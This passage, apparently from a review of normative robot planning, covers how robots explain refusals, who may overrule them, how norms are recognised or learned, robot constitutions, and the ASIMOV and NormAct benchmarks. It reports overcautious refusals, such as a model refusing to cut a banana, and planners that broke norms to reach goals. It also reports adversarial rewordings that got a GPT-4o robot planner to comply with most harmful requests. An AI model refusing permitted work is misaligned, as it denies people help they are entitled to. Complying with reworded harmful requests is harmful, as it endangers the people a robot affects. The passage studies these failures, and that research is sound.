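A core can be used to identify the privacy norm but not why anyone adopted it, because the norm's formula doesn't include its purpose. If the person asks why the robot may not take pictures in a washroom, whoever wrote the norm has to supply the reason, since no solver can derive it from the constraints. A designer could store a short reason with each norm for the robot to repeat.

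A core also doesn't show how the constraints lead to the failure. Eifler and colleagues leave the same question about their conflicts to future work. They suggest adding more plan properties to fill in the chain of causes, or looking for the smallest loosening of the problem that would remove the conflict.

The core also doesn't account for what the listener knows. A person who has worked in the building for years knows the rule about pictures but may not know that the robot needs a picture to count people, and a visitor may know neither. The method of Sreedharan and colleagues comes closest to handling this, but it infers the listener's knowledge only from her expectation that the task was possible. A robot could guess better from the conversation. If the listener has just said "I know you can't take pictures in there", the robot should explain that it needs a picture to count people.

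Finally, a core can help in finding an alternative, though it doesn't provide one. In the washroom, removing any of the seven constraints would make a plan possible, so each is a candidate for change. One option is to remove the norm. Changing the robot's location leads to a report on the wrong room, changing the bookkeeping amounts to pretending that the robot has already reported, and changing the goal means giving up the request. The useful change is to the constraint that reporting requires a picture, because the robot might be able to count people some other way, such as by listening at the door.

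### When the suggested fix is to drop the norm

Formally, a norm in a core is a constraint like any other, so someone could remove it. When a user asks the system of Fouilhé and colleagues how to make a task possible, it normally replies that she must give up one of the listed sets of goals. If the norm were on the list of goals, the robot would answer the washroom command by offering to give up either the report or privacy. The system of Lignos and colleagues would show the privacy rule and the person's order together as statements that cause the problem. In both cases, the easiest way for the person to get the report would be to delete the norm, and the people in the washroom would have no say in that decision.

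Assigning costs to changes doesn't by itself stop the planner from suggesting that a norm be lifted. Göbelbecker and colleagues gave almost every change the same cost in their experiments. If a designer treated norms the same way, lifting the privacy norm would have the same cost as repairing the camera. With a higher cost, the planner would suggest lifting the norm less often, but it would still do so whenever it found no other way to make the goal achievable.

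Removing the norms from the list of changeable constraints doesn't work either, because the robot could no longer identify the norm that blocks the goal. It is better to include every norm when looking for conflicts, but to exclude norms when looking for corrections, unless the person asking has the authority to waive them. The robot could then tell the resident who wanted the vacuuming done before noon that a later time would work. It would tell the person who gave the washroom command about the privacy norm, but would not invite her to lift it.

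An excuse can also teach someone how to deceive the robot. Suppose the ban on pictures doesn't apply when the washroom is closed for repairs. If the robot truthfully explains that it would take the picture if the washroom were closed, the person could then claim that the washroom is closed. Briggs and Scheutz's Nao robot accepted "I will catch you" without checking, and a planner that accepted new facts in the same way would approve the picture. But the building manager needs to hear about this exception when there is a leak to photograph, so the robot should either mention it only to people with the authority to close the washroom or require evidence of the closure before acting.

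## Telling a person why the robot refuses

A person who tells the robot to "report occupants" in the washroom can't do much with an unsatisfiable core. She needs a sentence or two that explain the problem and, if possible, suggest an alternative. Jackson and colleagues left this step to future work, noting that the wording would also have to be suitably polite for the situation.

### From a core to a sentence

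Three of the seven constraints in the washroom core are bookkeeping, and the person already knows a fourth, the goal, because she set it. The robot's answer should include the other three: its location, the need for a picture and the privacy norm. If it left out the need for a picture, she might wonder what a rule about photography has to do with her request.

The closest working example, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), is cruder. DIARC combines the rejected action with the reason for rejecting it. When a person tells the simulated robot to destroy a mug, it answers that it cannot "because destroy is forbidden action". If the problem is a forbidden state, the robot says only that the task "requires a forbidden state". In the washroom, that answer would be true but almost useless, because the person wouldn't learn which state was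 forbidden.

With better wording, the robot could answer in at least three ways:

- a bare refusal: "I can't do that."
- an explanation: "I can't report who is in the washroom, because I'd have to take a picture and I mustn't take pictures in there. I could make a noise at the door so that anyone inside can answer you."
- a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to photograph people in a washroom. It's wrong."

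If the robot simply refuses, the person might think its camera is broken and waste time getting it checked. A rebuke identifies the norm but accuses her of something she didn't do. She asked for a report and may not know that the robot needs a picture to make one. People will often be unaware that their goal requires a violation, because the request can sound harmless when the forbidden step appears only in the robot's plan.

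The explanation avoids both problems, but the robot should offer an alternative only if the planner has found a permissible plan for it. Here, the robot can make a noise without breaking any norm. Although the noise was pointless as a step towards a picture the robot would never take, it is useful as an alternative because the person can hear for herself whether anyone answers.

### What a clarifying question implies

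A robot that asks a clarifying question before refusing can wrongly imply that it is willing to comply. Suppose the building has two washrooms, and the robot asks which one the person means. She could reasonably conclude that it is willing to report on at least one of them. DIARC used to ask such questions as soon as it detected an ambiguity, before any moral check.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested whether a robot's clarifying question can change what people consider permissible. The 58 participants first watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. They rated how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over a computer, and most thought it clearly wrong. Half of them then saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left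 one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. When everyone rated knocking over a computer again, the ratings in the first group had risen by about one standard deviation more than in the second. Participants in the first group also became more likely to think that the robot itself would consider the act permissible.

Jackson and Williams explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which people assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for relevant information. A robot that would refuse to knock over either computer doesn't need to know which one the person means, so asking implies that it would knock one over. But the researchers acknowledge that the person's request alone might have made the act seem more acceptable.

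Their 2020 experiment helps to rule this out. All 80 participants watched a video of a person asking Pepper to steal "the cash box" from an office. In one version, Pepper asked whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it refused to steal either, because stealing was forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible, the robot as more intelligent, and its response as more appropriate. The request was the same in both videos, so it can't account for the difference. However, nobody rated the theft before watching, so Pepper's question may have weakened the norm, its refusal may have strengthened it, or both.

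Pepper's refusal came from a new procedure that checks each meaning of an ambiguous command before the robot replies. The robot copies its model of the world and simulates each meaning in the copy. If several meanings are permissible and feasible, it asks the person only about those. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the person meant that one and starts. If none is, it explains why each fails. For example, a robot told to "report who is in the room", but unsure whether this meant the study room or the washroom, would say it was assuming the study room.

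This saves time for people who meant something permissible, but the robot may guess wrong. Jackson and Williams suggest waiting for confirmation when a mistake would have serious consequences. The procedure also works poorly for a command such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of meanings, because a norm-aware planner would have to treat each one as a separate planning problem.

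### Refusing without lecturing

Many people who ask a robot for help would resent getting moral instruction instead. A refusal can threaten what politeness theory calls "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. Any refusal gets in the way of what people want to do, and a refusal on moral grounds also expresses disapproval of them for wanting to do it.

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) tested how strong a refusal should be. Its 58 participants watched the robot Pepper teach two people the game Battleship. When one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper responded either with a pointed question, such as whether the player was sure she should be asking, or with a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all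 four combinations of request and response and judged how harsh each response was.

| Request | Pointed question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | about right | too harsh |
| Wallet | not harsh enough | about right |

The evidence was very strong that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, but weak for the other three judgments. Answering the hint with the rebuke was also the only combination that clearly made the robot less likeable, so Jackson, Wen and Williams advise designers to choose the milder response when in doubt.

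The experiment also supports the complaint about lecturing. Participants judged how permissible a request was by the request itself, and the rebuke affected their judgments no more than the pointed question did. For the hint, the robot therefore lost goodwill by giving the rebuke, without making the norm seem any stronger. Together with the experiments on clarifying questions, this suggests that a robot weakens a norm by appearing willing to break it, and that a mild refusal can avoid this just as well as a harsh one.

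But a robot can't stay neutral by leaving the norm out. If it mentioned only a broken camera, it would imply that it would take the picture once the camera worked. A bare refusal doesn't imply this, but it leaves the person to guess the reason. None of these experiments tested whether a bare refusal weakens a norm. On this evidence, the robot should name the norm without criticising the person, as the explanation for the washroom does.

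Briggs and colleagues distinguish the norm the robot would break by obeying from the one the person has already broken by asking. Before it blames her, the robot should consider whether she knew her request would violate a norm. In the videos, anyone could see what was wrong with stealing a cash box or searching a wallet. "Report occupants" is not obviously wrong in the same way, so the finding that a rebuke suited the wallet request is no reason to rebuke the person at the washroom.

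The right wording also depends on who is listening and how much time there is. A public rebuke might reinforce the norm for onlookers, but it embarrasses the person more than a private one. When time is short, a refusal has to be brief. Briggs and colleagues describe a way to balance these considerations, in which the robot generates several wordings, ranks them separately on criteria such as politeness, and combines the rankings using weights that depend on the situation. How to set the weights is an open question. One proposal is to learn them from feedback such as "That was rude!"

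Learning from people's reactions also carries a risk, because those reactions can depend on the robot's apparent gender. In a 118-person follow-up to the Battleship experiment, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-presenting robot less. A robot that adjusted its wording to please men would therefore refuse less strongly when it presented as female.

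Most of this evidence comes from people who rated videos online, but the soda-can experiments measured behaviour. Participants who returned to the red tower usually told the robot to knock it down again, but roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. Protests also dissuaded people when a different robot had built the tower. However, the protests escalated to displays of distress, so the result may not apply to a calm explanation of a privacy norm.

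### When the task is also impossible

If the camera is broken as well, the robot has to choose whether to mention the norm, the camera or both. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked 97 people about requests with both kinds of problem in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025). In their videos, someone asks a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so the requests vary in difficulty and wrongness. Each participant saw three requests and chose the best of four responses to each.

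| Reason in the response | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The norm only | 132 | 45% |
| The norm and the robot's limited ability | 126 | 43% |
| The robot's limited ability only | 13 | 4% |
| None | 20 | 7% |

People chose a response that mentioned the norm in 89% of cases. Their preferences did not depend on how difficult or wrong the request was, although they considered even the request involving the empty cup fairly wrong.

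Participants who wanted the robot to cite only the norm tended to think its ability was irrelevant. One wrote that its skill at throwing shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid on people. Those who wanted it to give both reasons often said users should know the robot's limits, or that the person would stop asking if the task was impossible anyway.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that a robot should always give the norm and mention its abilities selectively. But they had told participants beforehand what the robot could do, so participants already knew that part of the answer. The person at the washroom may not know that the camera is broken, and she would want to know if she planned to send the robot to the study room next. The robot can give her both reasons only if it has looked for both, because a single minimal core would contain just one.

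### A rule or a role

A robot that names the norm could appeal to a rule ("I mustn't take pictures in washrooms") or to its role ("a good building assistant wouldn't photograph people in a washroom"). Supporters of role-based reasons often draw on Confucian role ethics, which centres morality on people's roles and relationships. Wen (2021) argues that role-based theories may make up for known limitations of norm-based ones, and proposes a model that combines them. Briggs and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which the robot has norms, a network of roles, and the actions that count as benevolent in each role.

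Some evidence suggests that moral reasons work better than purely factual ones, but it doesn't show whether the robot should appeal to rules or roles. Hanson and colleagues describe research by Malle and Phillips in which robots facing moral dilemmas kept people's trust and received less blame when they justified their decisions with a moral principle, but not when they only explained the causes correctly. In the washroom, "I'd have to take a picture" only gives a cause, so the robot also needs to say that it mustn't take one.

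In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) compared reasons for refusing based on the robot's role with reasons based on the situation. They wrote eight scenes in which a person makes an improper request. In one, a robot teacher is supervising an exam when a student asks it for the answer to question 7. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rank five prewritten responses to each scene. The robot could agree, refuse without a reason, or refuse because of the situation (it is supervising an exam), its role (a good teacher doesn't give students answers) or both. They then asked 100 people what the robot should do, and showed them GPT-4's top choice as the robot's response.

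GPT-4 ranked a refusal first in all eight scenes, and in seven of them that refusal mentioned the role. Eighty-one participants wanted the robot to refuse. When asked for the most important reason, 44 chose the role and the situation equally, 33 chose the situation and 23 chose the role. Only 36 chose the same reason as GPT-4, but 80 rated its response appropriate. The ratings depended on whether participants agreed that the robot should refuse, and there was moderate evidence that agreeing with GPT-4's reason made no difference.

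Participants gave a reason in 57 of the refusals they wrote themselves. They mentioned the situation in 32 of these, the robot's role in 12, and ethics, rules or fairness explicitly in 8. A few participants also offered an alternative, such as helping the student understand the exam question.

In a scene that resembles the washroom case, a pharmacist asks a robot to help dispense a patient's medication, which the robot has already dispensed. The request is innocent, and the pharmacist presumably doesn't know the medication has been dispensed. In their own refusals for this scene, people pointed to the situation eight times and to the role once. The role alone would be a baffling reason, since a good teammate normally does help dispense medication. The person at the washroom is also missing a fact, so the robot should begin by telling her that it needs a picture to count people.

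Wen and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its rankings are weak evidence about current models. Every request was also improper, and four of the five responses were refusals, so the study couldn't test whether the model would also refuse harmless requests. The participants' preferences don't depend on the model's age. Their readiness to accept a reason they wouldn't have given is worrying, because people might accept a plausible but false reason just as easily.

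A robot should give the reason that its planner actually used. The formula C ⟹ op(x) includes a rule and a situation but no role, so if the washroom robot appealed to being a good assistant, it would be citing a justification that played no part in its decision. The robot could truthfully cite its role only if its planner used norms attached to roles, as in the football example of Tomic and colleagues.

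### Who may overrule a refusal

In the study by Wen and colleagues, 19 participants thought that the robot should carry out the improper request, some of them because they believed that robots should always obey. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, take a middle position. They argue that a machine must justify its refusals, and that people should be able to overrule some of them because machines are sometimes wrong. Whether a user may do so depends on the grounds for refusing:

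| Grounds for refusing | Example | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | there is no food in the house for a sandwich | no |
| Danger to the user | a surgeon wants a robot to take a risky approach | yes |
| Danger to the surroundings | an industrial robot would endanger nearby workers | no |
| Danger to the machine | a passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | in an emergency |
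| An unethical, antisocial or illegal act | a user wants an assistant to send phishing emails | yes |
| Inefficiency | another robot is due to clean the floor | in an emergency |

To overrule a refusal, the user has to show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. If the refusal is based on a norm, Slavkovik and colleagues also require a dialogue in which the robot states the norm and the reasons for it. The user has to understand that she is about to violate the norm.

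Under this scheme, accepting liability would let the person at the washroom get her picture and let a user make an assistant send phishing emails. Slavkovik and colleagues allow this because they regard machines primarily as tools that extend a person's will. But they don't let a user overrule a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers can't consent to the risk as the user can. The people in the washroom haven't consented to a picture either, so the same argument should protect them. Liability determines who answers for the picture afterwards, but it doesn't restore their privacy. It would be more consistent to decide by who bears the harm than by whether the harm is classed as a safety or an ethical issue.

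The scheme is also unclear about danger to the user. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, but their general rule lets users overrule refusals meant to protect them. A surgeon who knows the risk differs from a pedestrian who can't see the car, so the robot should at least make sure the user knows about the danger before it obeys.

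The evidence a robot should require depends on how the person disputes the refusal. If she says the washroom is closed for repairs, the robot needs evidence of the closure, such as an entry in the maintenance schedule, and her rank is irrelevant. If she claims the authority to make an exception, the robot needs proof of who she is and a record of what she may authorise.

She might instead say that the people inside don't mind. Only they can waive their privacy, and all of them would have to agree. The robot could ask them from the door, but it couldn't tell whether everyone had answered without knowing how many people were inside, which is what she wanted it to find out. The Nao risked only itself when it accepted "I will catch you" without checking, but a robot that accepted "they don't mind" without checking would put other people at risk.

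An emergency weakens the case for refusing. If the building were on fire, a report on who was in the washroom could save lives, and few people inside would object to the picture. A designer can write that exception into the norm in advance, so that the robot doesn't have to check anyone's authority during the fire.

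## Recognising which norms apply here and now

A planner can refuse the washroom command correctly only if someone has written the privacy norm and the robot has recognised the washroom. If the norm is missing or the robot misreads the scene, checking the whole plan won't correct the mistake, and the planner can return a plan that satisfies every listed constraint but has the robot photograph people in a washroom.

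### From a laser scan to a room label

In Jackson and colleagues' system, the contexts that people write into the norms are places, which the robot recognises by laser. Its sensor measures distances in every direction and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The software divides this cloud into small boxes, called voxels, and computes several kinds of features for each. During training, it learns how much weight to give each kind of feature and each voxel. Voxels close to the sensor can be more informative because the laser records more detail there. The software then outputs a single label for the place, such as "corridor".

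A laser works in poor light, and people standing near the robot are less likely to block the laser's view of the room than a narrow-angle camera's. The method is also designed to handle furniture that moves from day to day.

The robot can recognise only places on a list it has from the start. If the building had a changing room that nobody had listed, the robot would have no label to which a norm could apply. Whether a norm is relevant also depends on more than the place. If someone were changing clothes in the study room, the robot would still label it "study room". Jackson and colleagues note that more kinds of perception could supply more kinds of context.

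### When the label is wrong

Suppose the robot is in the washroom, but the software labels the room a study room. The planner approves taking a picture, and the robot takes it. The robot's records show no violation because they place it in a study room.

Now suppose the robot labels the study room a washroom. The planner finds no permissible plan, and the robot refuses a harmless request. This mistake is easier to catch, because if the robot says that it mustn't take pictures in a washroom, the person can see that they are in a study room and correct the robot. This is another reason why the robot should name the place when it refuses.

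Nobody gets that chance with the first mistake, because a robot that has found a plan starts carrying it out. A designer could give people the chance by replacing the attention noise with a sentence such as "I'm about to photograph the study room." Anyone in the washroom would then know that something was wrong before the robot took the picture.

The two mistakes also differ in seriousness, but the planner can't account for this because it receives the label as a certainty. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the labels were wrong. If the software supplied probabilities, a designer could compare the expected harm of taking the picture with that of refusing. Suppose a forbidden picture is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. If p is the probability that the room is a washroom, refusing is better when 19p > 1 − p, or when p is above 5%. At 10%, the robot should refuse even though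 the room is probably not a washroom. Scanning again from another position or asking the person where they are would be better still.

### When the label stops being true

A planner can track a label that changes because the robot moves, since driving to the corridor has "in the corridor" as an effect. It has no similar way to anticipate what people will do. Under the frame axioms, someone who is asleep when planning starts stays asleep at every later step.

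Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, in *Too Cool for School*, give each fact a time interval instead. In their example, a robot in a children's hospital has to fetch Tom, who is still playing in his bedroom after lessons have started. If his roommate John is asleep there, the robot should beep and show its message on a screen instead of speaking. The planner infers the context "silent" from a sensor reading that John is asleep, and the context ends when the reading does. The robot can speak only when the context isn't "silent", so its choice depends on whether John is asleep when it delivers the message. Intervals can also lie in the future, so the planner can use a prediction such as "John will be at the entrance within two minutes".

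They tried this with a small wheeled robot. It chose the spoken message when nobody was asleep and the screen when the other child was asleep. The experimenter typed in the sensor readings, and the other child's state stayed the same throughout each trial. The trials show that context affects the plan, but not what the robot would do if John fell asleep while it was on its way. The planner is designed to take in new readings and replan, and here it could easily switch to the screen. A robot without a screen would find halfway through the task that it could no longer achieve its goal without breaking a norm.

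In a building, the place label is available continuously, so the robot can check it again just before any step that a norm might forbid.

### Inferring norms from what people do

Hand-written norms are easy to read and correct, but they cover only what their authors thought of. A robot could instead learn norms by watching people. One approach is to look for punishments, but these are rare where most people comply. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, propose a way to learn from compliance:

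1. The observer watches an agent's actions and works out which goal they serve.
2. A planner lists the other plans that would have achieved the same goal.
3. Anything in those plans that the agent avoided becomes a possible prohibition, unless an agent has done it while pursuing the same task.
4. Anything that agents do every time they carry out a task remains a possible obligation.

Suppose travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London or Amsterdam, and all of them choose Amsterdam. The observer infers that changing in London may be banned, but it would infer the same if London were just more expensive. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost or too few observations can lead the observer to infer false norms. A robot that learned a false ban would refuse harmless requests.

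Violations cause the opposite problem, because in the basic method a single traveller who changes in London permanently removes the ban. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each norm and keeps the norm if the ratio of for to against is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, a ban that people appeared to follow 60 times and broke 3 times would survive, because the ratio is 20. If they had broken it 10 times, the ratio would be 6 and the robot would drop it. A robot using this method would therefore lose any norm that people often break, however good the reasons for it.

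The contexts in this method are tasks rather than places, so the observer could learn the washroom norm only if "report on the washroom" were a task of its own. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test on simulated roads, in which a simpler version of the method found the norms when every driver complied. They leave a detailed evaluation to future work.

### Learning limits from operation logs

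*EvoPlan*, a robot planning system from July 2026, learns norms from recordings of robots and vehicles that behaved acceptably. The recordings are not labelled with the norms that were in force. The system produces a formula in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance.

The program needs bad examples as well as good ones, because a formula that permits everything fits every good example. It makes the bad examples by altering the recordings so that, for instance, a car speeds, follows too closely or runs a red light. Each alteration specifies only which direction is worse, such as faster or closer, not where the limit lies. An evolutionary search then proposes and modifies formulas, favouring simple ones that the original recordings satisfy by a wide margin and the altered recordings break.

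From driving logs, the search recovered rules such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. From recordings of people steering robots along pavements, it produced 17 conditions. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 metres at all times. Another is

□(crowd ≥ 3 ∨ clearance ≥ 0.6 m)

where □ means "always". Unless at least three people are nearby, the robot must keep 0.6 metres away. This has the same structure as the washroom constraint, with a context and a ban, but both numbers came from the recordings.

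The formula can act as a shield for a controller that was trained without it. The shield predicts the next five steps for each available action. If the controller's choice would break the formula when a person or vehicle is close, the shield substitutes a safer action. In a driving simulator, this reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and red-light violations by 77%. In simulated navigation among people, the shield reduced avoidable contacts by 82% and 93% for two controllers and changed their success rates by at most 1.1 percentage points. A contact counted as avoidable if the robot was moving forward with the person in front of it, so that stopping would have prevented the contact.

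The formula is less impressive at detecting trouble. It flagged 52% of the contacts between people and unshielded controllers, but also 22% of the periods without any contact.

People also still have to think of each kind of norm, even if they don't have to set the limits. When the researchers withheld every alteration that concerned crowding, the search retained only 4% of the detection they had provided. A privacy norm would be even harder to learn, because the system can't tell from speed and clearance whether a robot is taking pictures. It would need a record of when the camera was on and in which room, along with altered recordings in which the robot used it in the wrong place.

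EvoPlan can also check the routes of candidate plans before the robot moves, which brings it closer to a plan-level check. In the physical robot trials, however, a simple distance monitor, rather than the learned formula, triggered replanning.

### Robot constitutions

Rules in ordinary language can cover things that no sensor measures directly. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate robot constitutions, lists of such rules that go at the start of an AI model's prompt.

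The method begins with images of robots and people doing everyday tasks. An AI model proposes a change that makes the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

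This produces far too many rules, so the program keeps a rule only if it adds something new and doesn't create an ethical conflict with the others. The program can also amend rules. To do this, the model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. An amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

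To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues created the ASIMOV benchmark. It draws on the edited pictures, injury reports from hospitals in the United States, and ethical dilemmas. A typical question asks whether an instruction is undesirable in its context or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgments. In a second, adversarial mode, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now old:

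| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is well above the 58.6% without a constitution, but most of the difference comes from the adversarial mode. In normal mode, the 128 rules add only 4.1 points and do slightly worse than the two lines. This gain is uncertain because the model was given a vaguer question when it had no constitution. Detailed rules seem to help mainly when the model's own judgment is unreliable. Amending a constitution doesn't always help, and ten rounds reduced the average for the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

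Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before using it, but that is hard with the best one, which is about 300,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, and the lower score seems acceptable for a text that someone can read.

General rules can also make a robot refuse too much. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because another rule protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana objection a failure of common sense, but regard cutting an egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

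Each of the benchmark's questions about instructions covers a single instruction. "Report occupants" could easily pass because it doesn't mention a picture. A guardrail that applied the constitution to every step of a finished plan would be more likely to catch the problem.

Later versions of the benchmark come closer to testing a robot's decisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) tests physical common sense, such as judging whether a box is too heavy to lift. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot's software, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. A robot needs all three abilities to refuse well. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains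 in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The new model stopped a humanoid robot when someone was close and let it resume once the area was clear. These results concern physical danger, so a robot could do well on them and still violate people's privacy.

### Norms that the instruction leaves out

A planner may encode a norm and still fail to detect that it applies. Zhao and colleagues test for this failure with NormAct, which has eleven everyday tasks and 50 simulated scenes for each. In one, the planner must reach a bin across a road and should use the crosswalk. In another, it must mop a floor and should put the mop back afterwards. In a third, it must help a friend find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom.

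The planner receives a first-person picture, a map that numbers the objects in it, and a list of 18 actions, such as taking an object, knocking on a door or speaking to someone. Zhao and colleagues score the planner's actions, so it gets no credit for just saying it will be polite.

They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with no guidance, with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule. Each row of the table covers 1,650 trials:

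| Guidance | Norm kept | Goal reached and norm kept | Failed to infer the norm | Sacrificed the goal or the norm for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

In 779 of the trials without guidance, the planners reached the goal by breaking the norm. The broad reminder improved results without stating the rule, which suggests that the planners already had information about some of the norms they had been breaking. Even when given the rule, they reached the goal without breaking the norm in only about half of the trials.

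The effect varied widely between tasks. Planners almost never stayed out of the private bedroom without guidance (0.7%), but usually did when told the rule (71.3%). They never washed a used dish without guidance or after a general reminder to be considerate, but did so in 42.7% of trials when told to.

Stating the rule could also make them too cautious. In one task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking, while someone else nearby is free. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials that also achieved the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, the planner kept the norm but failed to ask for directions in half of the trials. In a robot that can refuse goals, the same tendency could produce needless refusals.

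To find out what kind of help works best, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of extra information:

| Extra information | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Note that another model wrote from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
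| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the facts, such as the presence of a marked crossing, helped almost as much as stating the rule. The general norms, drawn from a database of more than 150,000 entries, made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners have more trouble noticing relevant evidence than accessing general knowledge of norms. This fits the washroom case, where a library of privacy norms doesn't help a robot that doesn't know it is in a washroom.

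The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody checked whether the five norms from the database suited the scene, so a poor search could explain their small effect. Besides facts, the description of the bedroom also included an instruction for the planner to consider whether it should enter.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to produce the notes in the fourth row. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes. Its training pictures were separate from the test scenes but covered the same eleven tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model would identify an unfamiliar norm.

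NormAct doesn't test refusal. Zhao and colleagues verified that every scene has an acceptable solution, so the right response is always to do the task differently. A planner that would refuse a forbidden goal can get the same score as one that would break the norm whenever it had no alternative. A test of refusal could pair each scene with a version that has no acceptable solution. In the original ball task, the planner can succeed by telling the friend where the ball is. In the altered version, the friend would insist on having the ball while the bedroom's owner was away and nobody could give permission. The test would have to score both versions, since a planner that refused everything would pass the altered one.

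### Whose norms

Zhao and colleagues warn that norms differ between cultures, communities and relationships, and that their own rules are not a universal standard. But even people who share a setting and have the same description of it can disagree. For *Where Norms and References Collide*, 210 people judged 120 scenes, and the researchers kept the 51 in which the object implied by the norm received the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, the share who chose only that object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. Some of this disagreement may be about what the speaker meant rather than about the norm, but a robot that has to act on an instruction must deal with both.

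Each source of norms settles such disagreements differently. With hand-written norms, the operator decides. The ASIMOV benchmark uses votes to label its pictures, so a minority view of the egg would count as an error. EvoPlan's clearance of 0.48 metres reflects how the operators steered their robots. Pedestrians who would have liked more room had no direct say, and recordings from another country might give a different distance.

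Sermanet and colleagues reject a single constitution for every robot. A factory might want robots to freeze whenever people are around, whereas a hospital may need them to work close to people. An organisation can choose the rules in both places, but a home has no such organisation, and its residents may disagree about them.

The people who would bear the consequences should decide which norms apply, just as they should decide whether to overrule a refusal. The household can agree on whether the robot may use the decorative plates, but only the lodger can let it into the lodger's bedroom. Until a robot knows a household's rules, it can follow cautious defaults and ask when the answer would change its plan.

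If two residents set different bans, the robot can obey both, although it will refuse more requests. Conflicting obligations are harder to handle. For example, one resident may want the hall door shut at night, while another wants it open for the cat. No plan can satisfy both, and the robot can't work out which resident should prevail from better sensors or more training data, so it has to ask them to decide.

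## Language-model planners and separate plan checkers

Before a classical planner can refuse the washroom command, someone has to write down the actions, the facts and the norm. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write a plan directly from the request and a description of the scene. It may also have learned from that text that people expect privacy in a washroom. *SLoSa* (2026), a method for training small planning models for robots, describes the two approaches as having complementary strengths, since classical planners offer a principled solution if the formal description of the task is correct, and language models can interpret a high-level request.

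However, a language model's refusal isn't evidence that it has searched for a plan. The washroom planner rejects "report occupants" because it has found a contradiction among its constraints. A language model can produce a plausible, perhaps correct, reply that the task would invade people's privacy without checking whether the robot could count people by listening at the door.

Such refusals can also depend on the wording of the request. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave 70 harmful requests to a robot planner built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The planner refused almost 99% of them when they were plainly worded, but complied with 92.3% of adversarial versions that asked for the same kinds of harm.

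Developers therefore add separate checks. A check can screen the request, block steps while the model writes the plan, or test the finished plan.

### Screening the request

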